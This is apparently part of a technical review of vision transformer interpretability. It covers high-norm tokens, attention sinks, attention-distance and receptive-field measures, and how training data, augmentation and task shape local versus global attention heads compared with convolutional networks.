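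Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, give the strongest evidence that the position of a store is arbitrary. In OpenCLIP, a vision transformer trained on images with captions, they traced the high-norm tokens to a small set of units in the MLPs. They copied each unit's highest activation to a randomly chosen patch and set the unit to zero everywhere else. The high norm moved to that patch, and so did the CLS token's attention. Accuracy on ImageNet remained at 71.3 per cent when they moved the high norm to a blank extra token outside the image, but fell by about 20 per cent when they switched the units off.

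*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) qualifies the account of Darcet and colleagues. It reports high-norm tokens in small models too, although not in the small DINOv2. It also reports patches in DINOv2-L that attract a lot of attention without having a high norm, so an attention map alone cannot identify high-norm tokens. In two smaller models, classifying the image from a single high-norm token was about 10 percentage points more accurate than from an ordinary one. High-norm tokens lost information about their position much less consistently. In the giant DINOv2, accuracy at predicting position fell from 45 to 8 per cent, but in the two smaller models the differences were small and the two ways of scoring them disagreed.

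A recent result appears to contradict the idea of a global store. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) decomposed tokens into separate features and switched off the five most active ones. This reduced the similarity between the original and altered representations by 48 per cent for registers and by 0.3 per cent for the highest-norm patch tokens. They conclude that these patch tokens mainly carry texture and background.

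However, the experiment used one layer of the small DINOv2, which Baxevanakis and colleagues found to have no true high-norm tokens. Varma and colleagues treated the 2.37 per cent of tokens with the largest norms as high-norm. Switching off the five least active register features did nearly as much damage, 47 per cent, so the damage does not depend much on which features they remove. The result is weak evidence about high-norm tokens in larger models.

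Adding registers does not make the measures agree either. Fesser and colleagues found that registers in DINOv2-G take over most of the attention that sinks receive, and that both kinds of sink occur among the registers. This makes the background patches easier to interpret, but much of the attention then goes to tokens that have no position in the image.

### Matching a claim to a test

The result depends on how a token is removed. Setting its value vector to zero removes its contribution without changing the attention weights, while blocking attention to it also increases the weights on the other tokens. Masking a sink can also create a new one. In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) masked the strongest sinks one by one in CLIP, another model trained on images and captions. Each time, a token that had looked ordinary became the next sink. A small effect from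 masking one token may therefore mean only that another has replaced it.

The table adds attention weighted by the length of the values, since it is the simplest correction to MAD.

| Measure | What it takes as input | What it ignores | Claim it can support | Intervention that would check the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attention distance | One head's attention weights and the patch positions | Values, residual connections, MLPs, and attention to or from CLS and registers | The head attends to patches at a certain average distance, and may use them | Keep the weights fixed, replace the values of distant patches with values from another image, and measure the change in the head's output |
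| Attention weighted by value length | Attention weights, values and the head's output matrix | Cancellation between contributions, and everything later layers do | Distant patches supply a certain part of one head's update | Set the values of those patches to zero and compare the token after the layer |
| Effective receptive field | All the network's weights, a set of images, and derivatives | The effects of large changes, and whatever cancels when one averages | Small changes to certain pixels change the token | Replace patches at each distance with patches from other photographs and measure how much the token changes |
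| Attention rollout | The attention tables of all layers | Values, the true share of the residual connections, MLPs, and differences between heads | Attention provides a route from a patch to a token over several layers | Change the patch with the route open, then block attention along the route and see whether the token still responds |

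## What makes attention heads local or global?

An untrained vision transformer has no local heads. Its position embeddings are random and its attention scores are usually nearly equal, so every head's mean attention distance (MAD) is close to the uniform baseline of 7.3 patches on a 14×14 grid. Local heads develop during training and depend on the position information, images, augmentation and training task.

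### How a head can favour nearby patches

A head can become local by matching positions. It could also do so by matching content, since neighbouring patches often show the same thing, such as parts of one lawn. To test how much trained models rely on position, Kim and colleagues replaced the trained position parameters with random numbers, left all other weights alone, and compared effective receptive fields (ERFs) before and after. Nearby patches lost their extra influence on the central token and contributed about as much as distant ones.

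Kim and colleagues conclude that self-attention cannot locate patches by itself. The test supports this, but the query and key matrices had adapted to the trained position parameters, so replacing those parameters with random ones may also have disrupted content matching. The ERF of a network trained without any position information would show how much locality content alone can produce.

Some of these models use a relative position bias instead of position embeddings. The layer learns a number for each offset between query and key and adds it to the attention score before the softmax. Because the softmax takes exponentials, a patch whose bias is higher by 2 gets 7.4 times as much weight as another patch with the same content.

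Kim and colleagues fitted a two-dimensional Gaussian to the learned biases in each layer of three 12-layer models. In layers 1 to 10, the Gaussian explained more than 70 per cent of the variance (R² above 0.7) in 28 of the 30 fits. In layers 11 and 12, R² was at most 0.36 and the biases showed no spatial pattern. In the first ten layers, the Gaussians' standard deviations were between 4 and 8 patches and did not increase steadily with depth.

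These figures describe the bias, and attention can be much narrower. If the bias has height $a$ at the centre and standard deviation $\sigma$, a patch at distance $r$ with the same content as the query's own patch gets this fraction of its weight:

$$\exp\!\left(-a\left(1-e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}\right)\right) \approx \exp\!\left(-\frac{a\,r^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\quad\text{for small } r$$

Near the centre, attention is therefore a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{a}$. With $\sigma = 5$ and a height of 1, a patch five positions away still gets 67 per cent of the weight that the query's own patch gets. With a height of 10, it gets 2 per cent. The published fits give the shape of the preference but don't include heights, so they don't show how strong it is.

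### Why training favours neighbours

Position information alone does not explain why a network would attend to nearby patches. Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022), in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, address this question with a proof for a simplified case. They divide the patches of an artificial image into equal-sized sets. In one set, chosen at random for each image, every patch contains the same feature, with a plus or minus sign that matches the image's class. In the other sets, a patch usually contains only noise but sometimes contains the feature with a random sign. These misleading features outnumber the informative ones.

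Suppose an image of the positive class has 16 patches in four sets of four. The informative set contributes four features of +1, and each of the other sets happens to contain two features of −1. Adding up the whole image gives 4 − 6 = −2, which is the wrong class. If each patch instead averages over its own set, and the network cubes these averages before adding them, the informative patches contribute 4 × 1³ = 4 and the others contribute 12 × (−0.5)³ = −1.5. The total is +2.5, which is the right class.

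The proof covers one layer with a single head whose attention weights depend only on position. Jelassi and colleagues show that such a network could classify the images correctly without attending within sets, but that gradient descent ends, with high probability, at a solution in which each patch's highest attention scores are with patches in its own set. Early in training, the network learns to detect the feature while its attention stays nearly uniform, so the misleading features still cause many errors. Reducing these errors requires changing the attention scores, and the gradient raises scores within a set faster than scores between sets.

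The patches in a set need not be adjacent, so the theorem is about finding related patches wherever they are. To illustrate this, Jelassi and colleagues cut 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-100 images into squares and rearranged the squares in the same way in every image. Two convolutional networks lost accuracy when the squares were small, while a vision transformer did equally well at every size. Its position embeddings showed no local pattern on the rearranged grid, but when the researchers undid the rearrangement, patches that were neighbours in the original images had similar embeddings.

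A head that attends to a patch's original neighbour would have a MAD of 1 patch on normal images. If the patches were fully shuffled across this 16×16 grid, attending to that same neighbour would give a MAD of about 8 patches, the uniform baseline. Short attention distances therefore reflect the fact that related content in photographs tends to be close together.

The related content has to be in the images themselves. In another experiment, Jelassi and colleagues used patches of random noise and took the labels from a small convolutional network. A one-layer transformer reached a low test error, but its position embeddings did not learn the convolution's pattern.

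The proof's simplification to position-only attention matters less here than its restriction to one layer and one head. On ImageNet, a very small vision transformer reached 68.9 per cent accuracy with position-only attention and 71.9 per cent with ordinary attention. But because the proof covers only one layer with one head, it cannot explain why a real layer contains both local and global heads.

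### ImageNet alone or 300 million images

Raghu and colleagues found local heads in the lowest layers of ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 when the models were pretrained on JFT-300M, but not when they were trained only on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million images. The smaller ViT-B/32 developed local heads there even when trained only on ImageNet.

The two large models were also much less accurate without JFT-300M, whereas ViT-B/32 performed about equally well with or without it. Raghu and colleagues suggest that using local information early is important for good performance, which is possible, but overfitting could cause both the low accuracy and the missing local heads. A label from 1,000 classes carries at most 10 bits, so ImageNet's labels amount to about 12 million bits, while ViT-L/16 has about 300 million weights. A network this large can memorise many of its training labels instead of finding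 patterns that recur across images.

ViT-B/32 differs from the large models in both size and patch width. Training a ViT-B/16 and a ViT-L/32 on ImageNet in the same way would separate the two factors.

Local heads may form with far fewer than 300 million training images. Raghu and colleagues also trained models on parts of JFT-300M and compared their internal representations with those of models trained on all of it. With 3 per cent of the images, about 9 million, the representations in the lower layers were already very similar to those of the fully trained models. They did not measure attention distances in the models trained on less data, so it is only a guess that those models also had local heads.

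### CutMix on small images

Santiago Toledo and Martínez asked whether the training recipe can produce local heads without more data. They trained a vision transformer with 2.4 million weights, 8 layers and 8 heads per layer on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes. They set a fifth of these images aside for validation. The architecture and optimiser stayed the same, and they tried every combination of three techniques:

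- AutoAugment changes the shape and colours of the training images.
- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area.
- Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others.

The table gives the lowest MAD among the model's 64 heads, as a fraction of the diagonal and in patches. Uniform attention on this 8×8 grid would give 0.418, or 4.1 patches.

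| Techniques | Test accuracy | Lowest MAD | In patches | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 0.316 | 3.1 | 0.551 |
| Label smoothing | 49.2% | 0.315 | 3.1 | 0.635 |
| AutoAugment | 55.2% | 0.254 | 2.5 | 0.763 |
| AutoAugment, label smoothing | 55.6% | 0.210 | 2.1 | 0.644 |
| CutMix | 55.1% | 0.021 | 0.2 | 0.096 |
| CutMix, label smoothing | 55.1% | 0.024 | 0.2 | 0.106 |
| CutMix, AutoAugment | 60.3% | 0.009 | 0.1 | 0.054 |
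| All three | 63.4% | 0.008 | 0.1 | 0.047 |

All four models trained with CutMix have a minimum of 0.024 or less, and all four without it have 0.210 or more. Each row comes from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. But if CutMix made no difference, the four CutMix runs would have the four lowest minimums by chance only 1 time in 70, so the effect on this dataset is very probably real.

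The claim that AutoAugment has "no independent effect on locality" is weaker. Adding AutoAugment lowered the minimum from 0.316 to 0.254 with the plain recipe and from 0.315 to 0.210 with label smoothing. It also lowered the minimum in both comparisons with CutMix. Four reductions out of four would happen by chance once in 16 times, so AutoAugment may well have a small effect of its own, which repeated runs could confirm or rule out.

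A minimum over 64 heads also describes only one head. Santiago Toledo and Martínez show maps of all heads for two of the recipes, and distances are shorter across the whole first layer with all three techniques than with none. The share of heads below, for example, half the uniform baseline would summarize each condition more robustly.

The most local head in each CutMix model puts little attention on the patches next to the query. By the same calculation as for the head at 0.008, even the head at 0.024 keeps at least 76 per cent of its attention on the query's own patch. This fits poorly with the proposed explanation that CutMix forces early layers to extract information from local neighbourhoods, though that explanation may still apply to other heads in the first layer.

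CutMix makes adjacent patches more likely to come from the same photograph than patches chosen at random. Suppose it pastes a block of 4×4 patches into the middle of an 8×8 grid. Two different patches chosen at random come from the same photograph 62 per cent of the time, while two adjacent patches do so 86 per cent of the time. A head that averages over the whole grid would mix evidence for two classes, and one that attends mainly to nearby patches would mostly avoid this.

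Results on other datasets show that CutMix is not sufficient to produce very local heads. On CIFAR-10, the minimum attention distance fell from 0.317 with none of the three techniques to 0.199 with all of them. On Tiny-ImageNet, where milder colour changes replaced AutoAugment, it fell from 0.301 to 0.244. Even with CutMix, the most local head on Tiny-ImageNet had a longer reach than that of the CIFAR-100 model trained with only AutoAugment and label smoothing. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images and the same image size, so the number of classes may matter.

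Training time could also contribute. Each CIFAR run stopped after 20 epochs without an improvement in validation accuracy, so runs with stronger augmentation may have lasted longer. Santiago Toledo and Martínez did not track when local heads appeared. They propose testing CutOut, which blanks out a rectangle, and Mixup, which blends two whole images. If the cause is the sharp boundary between two photographs, neither should work as well as CutMix.

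The study is also evidence against a simple rule that the amount of data per weight determines whether local heads develop. The CIFAR-100 model, with about 60 weights per training image, developed no local heads without CutMix, while ViT-B/32 on ImageNet developed them with about 70.

### Labels, captions, matching views or hidden patches

A training recipe includes the task as well as the images and augmentation. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) compared six ViT-B/16 models trained on different tasks by measuring their attention distances on 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

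| Model | Training task | Training data | Heads in the last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Predict the class label | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | Global only |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 400 million pairs | Global only |
| DINO | Give matching outputs for different views of an image | ImageNet, no labels | Global only |
| MoCo v3 | Recognise views of the same image | ImageNet, no labels | Global only |
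| MAE | Reconstruct the pixels of hidden patches | ImageNet, no labels | Local and global |
| BEiT | Predict a code for each hidden patch | ImageNet, no labels | Local and global |

In all six models, the first layers had many global heads, and the average attention distance then dropped around layers 3 to 6. It rose again in the first four models but stayed lower in MAE and BEiT. This dip does not fit the steady increase that Dosovitskiy and colleagues described. The profiles of Raghu and colleagues omit the middle layers, so they could not have shown the dip. For the same reason, their profiles of ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 trained only on ImageNet cannot rule out local heads in those layers.

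Walmer and colleagues repeated the measurement on 20 models of different sizes, with patches from 8 to 32 pixels wide. The profile depended mainly on the training task and very little on model size or patch width.

They attribute the late local heads to MAE and BEiT having to restore every part of the image. A class label or a match between two views depends on the whole image, while the best clues to a hidden patch's colours are often beside it. BEiT also has no separate decoder, so its last layers must produce the reconstruction. MAE has a decoder, which users discard after pretraining, but the late layers of the larger MAE models resemble their early layers, possibly because they do part of the decoding.

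The six models differ in more than their training tasks. MoCo and MAE make the closest comparison, since both were trained on ImageNet without labels and with the same batch size. But MoCo's training images were also recoloured and blurred, while MAE's were only cropped, resized and sometimes flipped. MAE also hides 75 per cent of the patches during training, so its encoder receives only 49 of 196, and on average two of a patch's eight neighbours are visible. Walmer and colleagues measured attention on complete images, which MAE's encoder never received in pretraining.

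Other work also links the training task to whether heads are local or global. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) measured the heads of DeiT (supervised), MoCo v3 (contrastive) and SimMIM (another model that reconstructs hidden patches). MoCo resembled DeiT, while SimMIM had both local and global heads in every layer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) derives a similar contrast mathematically, in which masked reconstruction leads to diverse attention patterns and contrastive learning leads to global ones.

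Fine-tuning on labels removes much of the difference between MAE-pretrained and supervised models. *An Experimental Study on Exploring Strong Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2024) found that MAE pretraining gave a small model much shorter attention distances and lower entropy than random initialisation. After fine-tuning, its attention was very similar to that of a model trained on labels from the start, except in the middle layers, where it remained more concentrated.

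Heads described as "global" also behave differently across these models. In the middle and late layers of the supervised model and CLIP, Walmer and colleagues found heads that attend to a few scattered patches, often the same ones across heads and layers. The positions of these patches change from image to image and seem unrelated to the content. These patterns look like the attention sinks described earlier. If every query attends to the same patch, and that patch's position is random in each image, the average distance over many images is 7.3 patches, equal to the uniform baseline. Late heads in DINO and MoCo focus on the main object instead.

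Local heads differ in where they attend. Walmer and colleagues centred each attention map on its query, then averaged the maps over all images. Some heads attended almost only to the query's own patch, some to a neighbourhood around it, and some to a strip along a row or column. Others attended to a point slightly above, below or beside the query.

These offset heads appeared in all 20 models, including CLIP, whose only augmentation was a random square crop. In supervised and contrastive models they usually occurred only in the first three to six layers, but MAE and BEiT had them in deeper layers too. An offset head can detect that one feature lies directly to the left of another, whereas a head with a symmetrical neighbourhood can detect only that the two are close. Walmer and colleagues call offset heads "fundamentally necessary", but their presence in every model shows only that training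 reliably produces them. Proving that they are necessary would require removing them or preventing them from forming.

The wider collection of models includes a ViT-L/16 and a ViT-H/14 trained on ImageNet with MAE, and both have local heads. The number of images therefore cannot fully explain why the large supervised models failed to learn local heads. One label per image may be too little to learn from, whereas MAE has to predict 147 hidden patches for each image. MAE, DINO, MoCo and CLIP did not use CutMix in training, so local heads do not require it.

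### Growing a network during training

The newest measurements show that two networks with the same final architecture, images and task can still have different profiles. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) started with four-layer networks and repeatedly inserted copies of four existing layers until the networks had 24 or 32 layers. They compared these with networks that had their full depth from the start and trained for the same number of steps. They trained all the models on ImageNet without labels, using either MAE or DINOv3, a recent successor to DINO.

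The grown MAE models alternated between global and more local attention every four layers, matching the copied blocks. This pattern persisted through long training at full depth, even as the copies' weights diverged. The grown DINOv3 models shifted from local to global attention earlier than the fixed-depth models did. These DINOv3 models were trained on far fewer images than the released versions, which may therefore have different attention profiles.

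Growing the network also improved its features. A linear classifier on the output of the 24-layer MAE model reached 63.6 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 60.3 per cent for a model of fixed depth, and pretraining took about a fifth less computation. The experiment does not show that the new attention pattern caused the gain, because growing the network changed the weights in many other ways.

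### Adding a local preference by hand

Kim and colleagues tested more directly whether a local preference helps. They added a Gaussian bias to every attention score. The bias is highest at the query's own patch, so attention favours nearby patches from the start. Each layer learns the height and width of its Gaussian and can reduce the height to zero.

On ImageNet, the bias raised the accuracy of three models by 0.03 to 0.15 percentage points. With 50,000 test images and an accuracy near 81 per cent, the sampling error of a single result is about 0.17 points, so these gains could be due to chance. Gains on smaller datasets were often larger, ranging from 2.5 to 3.2 points on a set of car models and from 0.2 to 1.3 points on a set of pet breeds.

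Models of this size seem to learn a useful preference for nearby patches from ImageNet without the added bias. However, the largest model tested was ViT-B/16, and ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 did not develop local heads. Adding the bias to those two models and training them on ImageNet labels alone would show whether the lack of local heads contributed to their poor accuracy or was only a symptom of overfitting.

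## Do vision transformers go from local to global as convolutional networks do?

People who compare vision transformers with convolutional networks often say that both learn a hierarchy from local to global. That statement combines three claims, which need separate tests:

- Units in early layers use small regions of the image.
- The region grows steadily with depth.
- Units in late layers lose their tie to one location.

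A network can satisfy one of these without the others. For example, in the 12 layers of uniform attention with a gain of 0.1, the region grows with depth even though no head is local. The final token still depends more on its own patch than on any other.

### Attention can imitate convolution

*On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers* (Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi, 2019) proved that a self-attention layer can compute anything that a convolutional layer can. A 3×3 convolution multiplies the input at each of the nine positions centred on a pixel by a separate weight matrix and adds the results. Nine attention heads can do the same if each always attends to a different one of these positions, because every head has its own value and output matrices.

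For this to work, a head must attend to a fixed offset whatever the image shows. Cordonnier and colleagues remove the image content from the attention scores and use a relative position encoding, so that the score depends only on the offset $\delta$ between query and key. Apart from a constant, which the softmax ignores, the score is

$$-\alpha\,\lVert\delta-\Delta\rVert^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the offset the head should attend to and $\alpha$ sets how sharply it does so. Away from the image border, the target position gets 32 per cent of the attention if $\alpha$ is 1, 97 per cent if it is 5 and 99.98 per cent if it is 10.

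The proof needs $K^2$ heads for a $K\times K$ kernel, treats each pixel as a token, and leaves out residual connections and normalisation. In *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) extended the proof to patches. They showed that nine heads are enough for any kernel less than twice as wide as a patch, and that eight are too few to express every 3×3 convolution.

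ViT-Base has 12 heads per layer, but it does not meet the other conditions. Each head would have to be as wide as a whole token, which is 768 entries, but the heads in ViT-Base have 64. With 16-pixel patches, each output channel takes up 256 entries, so a token has room for only three channels. The construction also requires a position term separate from the content, which the position embeddings of a standard vision transformer do not provide.

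A standard transformer layer may still approximate a convolution. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that patches close together learn similar position embeddings, which attention heads can use to weight nearby patches more heavily.

Even where the theorem applies, it gives no reason to expect a local-to-global order. The nine heads can attend to any nine offsets, including distant ones, so a network could equally go from global to local. Cordonnier and colleagues also distinguish what a layer can do from what it learns, and they trained several six-layer attention networks on CIFAR-10 to see what the layers learn.

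In one version, every head had a Gaussian attention pattern with a learned centre and width. The centres started at random and ended up in a grid around the query. They stayed close to the query in layers 1 and 2, while some moved further away in layers 3 to 6. This network reached 93.8 per cent accuracy, the same as a small ResNet. But the Gaussian limited each head to one area, so part of the convolutional pattern was built in. When the network could learn any encoding of the offsets and also use image content, only some heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to a fixed offset, and accuracy was 87.1 per cent.

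Cordonnier and colleagues also trained a version that allowed stretched Gaussians, then removed the 15 of its 54 heads that attended to very thin strips or almost uniformly. This left five of the six layers with fewer than nine heads, too few to express every 3×3 convolution. After a little more training, accuracy returned to 93.4 per cent, so the network did not need the full capacity that the theorem describes.

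### Do early layers use small regions?

Raghu and colleagues compared the effective receptive fields (ERFs) of vision transformers with those of a ResNet-50, using absolute gradients measured after the residual addition and averaged over 32 images. In the early layers, the ResNet's ERFs were highly local, while the transformers' ERFs were larger, although the centre patch dominated them.

Part of this difference comes from the patches. A token in ViT-B/32, one of the models they measured, covers 32×32 pixels before any attention. In a ResNet-50, even the theoretical receptive field stays below 32 pixels until the ninth convolutional layer, where it reaches 35. A fairer comparison would report how much influence comes from outside the token's own patch, since only attention can add that.

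Some heads in the lowest layers attend to most of the image, which no early convolutional layer can do. Raghu and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers represent a set of images, to test whether these global heads also produce different features.

To calculate CKA, run the same $m$ images through both layers. Each layer gives a matrix of features with one row per image. Multiplying this matrix by its transpose gives an $m\times m$ table of similarities between images. If $K'$ and $L'$ are the two layers' tables, shifted so that every row and column averages zero, then

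$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K'_{ij}L'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K'^{\,2}_{ij}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L'^{\,2}_{ij}}}$$

The result is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. If each layer has a single feature, and three images have the values 1, 0 and −1 in the first layer and 1, 1 and −2 in the second, CKA is 0.75. If the second layer's values were 2, 0 and −2, CKA would be 1, because scale doesn't affect it. The layers can have different numbers of features, since the formula uses only the tables of images.

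Raghu and colleagues sorted the heads of the first transformer layer by attention distance and compared subsets of them with early ResNet layers. Similarity to the ResNet layers fell steadily as attention distance grew, so the local heads produce features more like those of early convolutions than the global heads do.

They describe this as an interventional test, but they only selected heads and did not change the network. The result does not show how much the transformer depends on what its early global heads compute. Removing those heads and comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing an equal number of local heads would show that.

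Comparing whole layers with CKA leads to a similar conclusion. The lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's, so the transformer needed fewer layers to reach similar features. This could be due to the transformer's large patches or its early access to the whole image. Raghu and colleagues caution that CKA reduces a comparison to a single number and can miss finer differences.

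Early layers are therefore only partly local, because each token depends mainly on its own patch but many of the heads that update the tokens attend to distant patches.

### Does the region grow steadily with depth?

Attention distance often does not grow steadily with depth. In Walmer and colleagues' profiles, it dips after the first layers. Effective receptive fields are the better comparison with convolutional networks, because their hierarchy is about which pixels reach a unit.

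In the maps of Raghu and colleagues, the ResNet's receptive fields grew gradually, while the transformer's became much more global about halfway through the network. Huang, Kotar and colleagues (2024) came to a different conclusion in *Are ViTs as global as we think?* They asked whether similar receptive fields might explain why transformers and convolutional networks predict neural responses in the visual cortex about equally well.

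They measured a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a DINO model, a ResNet-50 and a VGG network, and compared trained with untrained copies. In each layer, they took the absolute gradient from a central region that covered the same fraction of the grid in every model. For the transformers, they did this both before and after the residual addition that follows attention. They then summarised each map $M$ as

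$$\frac{1}{M_{\max}}\int_0^R r\,E_r[M]\,dr$$

where $E_r[M]$ is the average influence at distance $r$ from the centre and $M_{\max}$ is the highest value in the map.

The fields were strongly local after the addition in both trained and untrained transformers. Before the addition, the untrained transformer's field was large and almost uniform outside the central patches. Training made it much smaller and gave more weight to the pixels around the centre. Huang and colleagues conclude that trained transformers "roughly resemble" a convolutional network in how their receptive fields grow.

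In their measure, the factor $r$ accounts for the larger number of pixels in a wider ring; it does not give distant pixels extra weight. The integral equals the total influence divided by $2\pi$, so the score is an area proportional to the total influence divided by the peak. For a Gaussian map, the score equals the square of the standard deviation. For a map with a sharp peak and a faint background, it depends mostly on the height of the peak.

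The table gives this area and the influence-weighted mean distance for the network with uniform attention and a gain of 0.1, on a 14×14 grid.

| Where the map starts | Total influence divided by peak | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, after the addition | 1.1 patches | 0.7 patches |
| Layer 6, after the addition | 1.8 patches | 3.2 patches |
| Layer 12, after the addition | 3.1 patches | 5.0 patches |
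| Any layer, before the addition | 196 patches | 7.3 patches |

After 12 layers, the field's area is only 1.6 per cent of what a flat map would give, but its mean distance is 68 per cent of the flat-map value. Researchers could therefore call the same field local or global, depending on which measure they use.

Very different fields can also have similar areas. With 16-pixel patches, the final map in the table has the same area as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 11 pixels. Almost all of the Gaussian's influence comes from within 34 pixels of the centre, whereas two thirds of the transformer's influence comes from an even background over the whole image. Similar areas for transformers and convolutional networks are therefore weak evidence that their receptive fields have similar shapes.

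This is a likely reason for the disagreement with Raghu and colleagues, who looked at maps that show a growing background. Differences in training are a less likely reason. Raghu and colleagues trained their main models on the labels of JFT-300M, but Huang and colleagues' two transformers gave similar results despite being trained differently from each other. Kim and colleagues likewise found only small differences between the ERFs of several models that had almost the same architecture but different training.

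Measuring before rather than after the residual addition changes the result greatly, as the last row of the table shows. This difference cannot explain the disagreement about a shift halfway through the network, because both groups measured after the addition. It may explain why they describe the attention output before the addition so differently. Raghu and colleagues stress that late attention steps gather information from the whole image, while Huang and colleagues stress that training makes the attention step more local. Both can be true if training shrinks the receptive field but leaves it very wide.

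The drop in the score after training may also exaggerate the change. If one patch in a flat map became ten times as bright as the others, the area would fall from 196 to 20.5 patches, even though the other patches would still account for 95 per cent of the influence. The trained maps do show more weight around the centre, so the change is probably real, but the score doesn't measure its size reliably.

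Measuring before the addition can also distort a convolutional network's profile. Raghu and colleagues found that the ResNet's receptive field seemed to shrink at blocks 4, 8 and 14, where a new stage begins, if they left out the shortcut around the block. It did not shrink when they included the shortcut.

Both groups agree that the region affecting a token grows with depth. It is unclear whether this region grows as gradually as in a convolutional network, because neither group reports how influence falls off with distance. Computing this falloff at every layer, for the same trained weights, would answer the question.

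### Growth after training on simulated retinal waves

*Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* provides the clearest evidence that training can cause the growth. Lalit Pandey, Justin Wood and Samantha Wood trained small vision transformers on simulated retinal waves, the bursts of activity that spread across the retina before birth. The models had four, five or six layers, and each layer had as many attention heads as the model had layers. The images were 64 pixels wide and split into 8-pixel patches.

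Pandey and colleagues trained the models on up to 160,000 images from a simulator with settings for chicks. The models had to give similar outputs for images within the same 300-millisecond window, which held three images, and different outputs for images from different windows. They trained each model three times, starting from different random weights.

In trained models of all three sizes, receptive fields grew from layer to layer, and they grew more in models trained on more images. They hardly grew in untrained models or when the researchers scrambled the order of the images.

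The measurement follows the gradient method of Huang and colleagues, starting from the average of a layer's central 3×3 or 4×4 tokens. It summarises the resulting map differently, by rescaling the values to sum to 1 and computing the spatial variance, which is the average squared distance from the map's centre of gravity.

If $g_{ij}$ is the rescaled value at row $i$ and column $j$, and $(\bar{i},\bar{j})$ is the centre of gravity, the variance is

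$$\mathrm{Var}=\sum_{i,j}\left[(i-\bar{i})^2+(j-\bar{j})^2\right]g_{ij}$$

A map that evenly fills the central 4×4 patches has a variance of about 170 square pixels, and one that evenly fills the whole image has 682. Variance squares the distances, so a faint background raises it considerably. The area measure behaves in almost the opposite way, because a sharp peak keeps it small.

The increase does not prove that later heads attend further away. In a six-layer model with uniform attention in every layer and the central 4×4 tokens, the variance rises only from 176 in layer 1 to 200 in layer 6 with a gain of 0.01, but from 289 to 576 with a gain of 0.3. If training only strengthened the updates from attention, receptive fields would start to grow with depth even though every head stayed equally global. Measuring attention distances in the same models would show whether the heads also changed.

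A smaller concern is that rescaling subtracts the lowest value in the map before making the values add up to 1, which would remove a perfectly even background. But derivatives normally differ from pixel to pixel within a patch and some are close to zero, so the subtraction probably removes little.

The test images are also a narrow sample, since all 29 show the same object turning from side to side on a white background. They look very unlike the retinal waves, and fields measured on photographs could be different.

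Pandey and colleagues take the result with scrambled images as evidence that the models need smoothly changing input. But they reshuffled the images after every pass through the data, so the images in a window had no lasting relation to each other and the model had little to learn. The control shows that growth requires successful learning. Training on the same images with a task that does not involve time, such as restoring hidden patches, would test whether smooth motion matters.

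The study also found that early layers became sensitive to edges and later layers to shapes. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) generated images that strongly activate particular features of ordinary vision transformers and found a similar progression from textures to parts to whole objects. This resembles convolutional networks, but features can become more complex from layer to layer without drawing on a larger region of the image, so spatial extent still has to be measured separately.

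### Do late tokens lose their tie to one location?

Later units in a convolutional network still have positions on a grid, but their receptive fields are wide and overlap heavily. Raghu and colleagues tested how closely late units correspond to their own locations by calculating CKA between a final-layer token and the pixels of each image patch. A high score means that images with similar pixels in that patch also have similar tokens.

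In the transformers, tokens in the interior of the image were most similar to their own patch. Tokens at the edge were also similar to other edge patches, possibly because the edges of photographs often show the same background. For the ResNet-50, a token was all the features at one grid position. These tokens were about equally similar to patches across a broad area. Tokens from earlier ResNet-50 layers were better localised, but still less so than those from the transformers.

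By this test, late transformer tokens are more closely tied to one location than late ResNet units are. At least part of the difference comes from how each network classifies the image. The ResNet averages all positions first (global average pooling), whereas the transformer uses the CLS token. When Raghu and colleagues trained a transformer with global average pooling instead, its late tokens were much less localised.

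They confirmed this by training a separate linear classifier on each token, with ten labelled images per class. In the last layers, single tokens from the ResNet and the pooled transformer predicted the class well, but patch tokens from the CLS transformer did poorly. In the pooled transformer, one token predicted the class almost as well as the average of all tokens.

Pooling trains every final token to provide evidence for the class of the whole image. In a CLS transformer, the classifier does not use the final patch tokens, so the training loss does not favor making them either global or local. VGG-16 would be a useful comparison because it is a convolutional network that does not average over positions, and its classifier has separate weights for each position.

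Ghiasi and colleagues agree that patch tokens stay local through most of the network but disagree about the last layer. In the middle layers of a ViT-B/16, they found features that responded to particular parts of an image. One was active on gravel but not on the lizard standing on it. In the last layer, a feature for shopping carts was active almost evenly across the image.

They then applied the classifier trained on the CLS token to the final patch tokens without further training. Accuracy averaged 75.8 per cent across patch positions and reached 80.2 per cent at the best position, compared with 84.2 per cent for CLS. They conclude that the last layer mixes all tokens, much as average pooling does. Since the same weights update CLS and the patch tokens, a layer that gathers information for CLS may also gather it for all the other tokens as a side effect.

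In another experiment, they left CLS out of the first 11 layers and added it only in the last, with the same starting value for every image. The model still classified 78.6 per cent of images correctly, so one layer is enough to collect most of the information needed for the class. This does not prove that the unmodified network collects this information only in the last layer, and the loss of 5.6 points suggests that the earlier layers contribute something.

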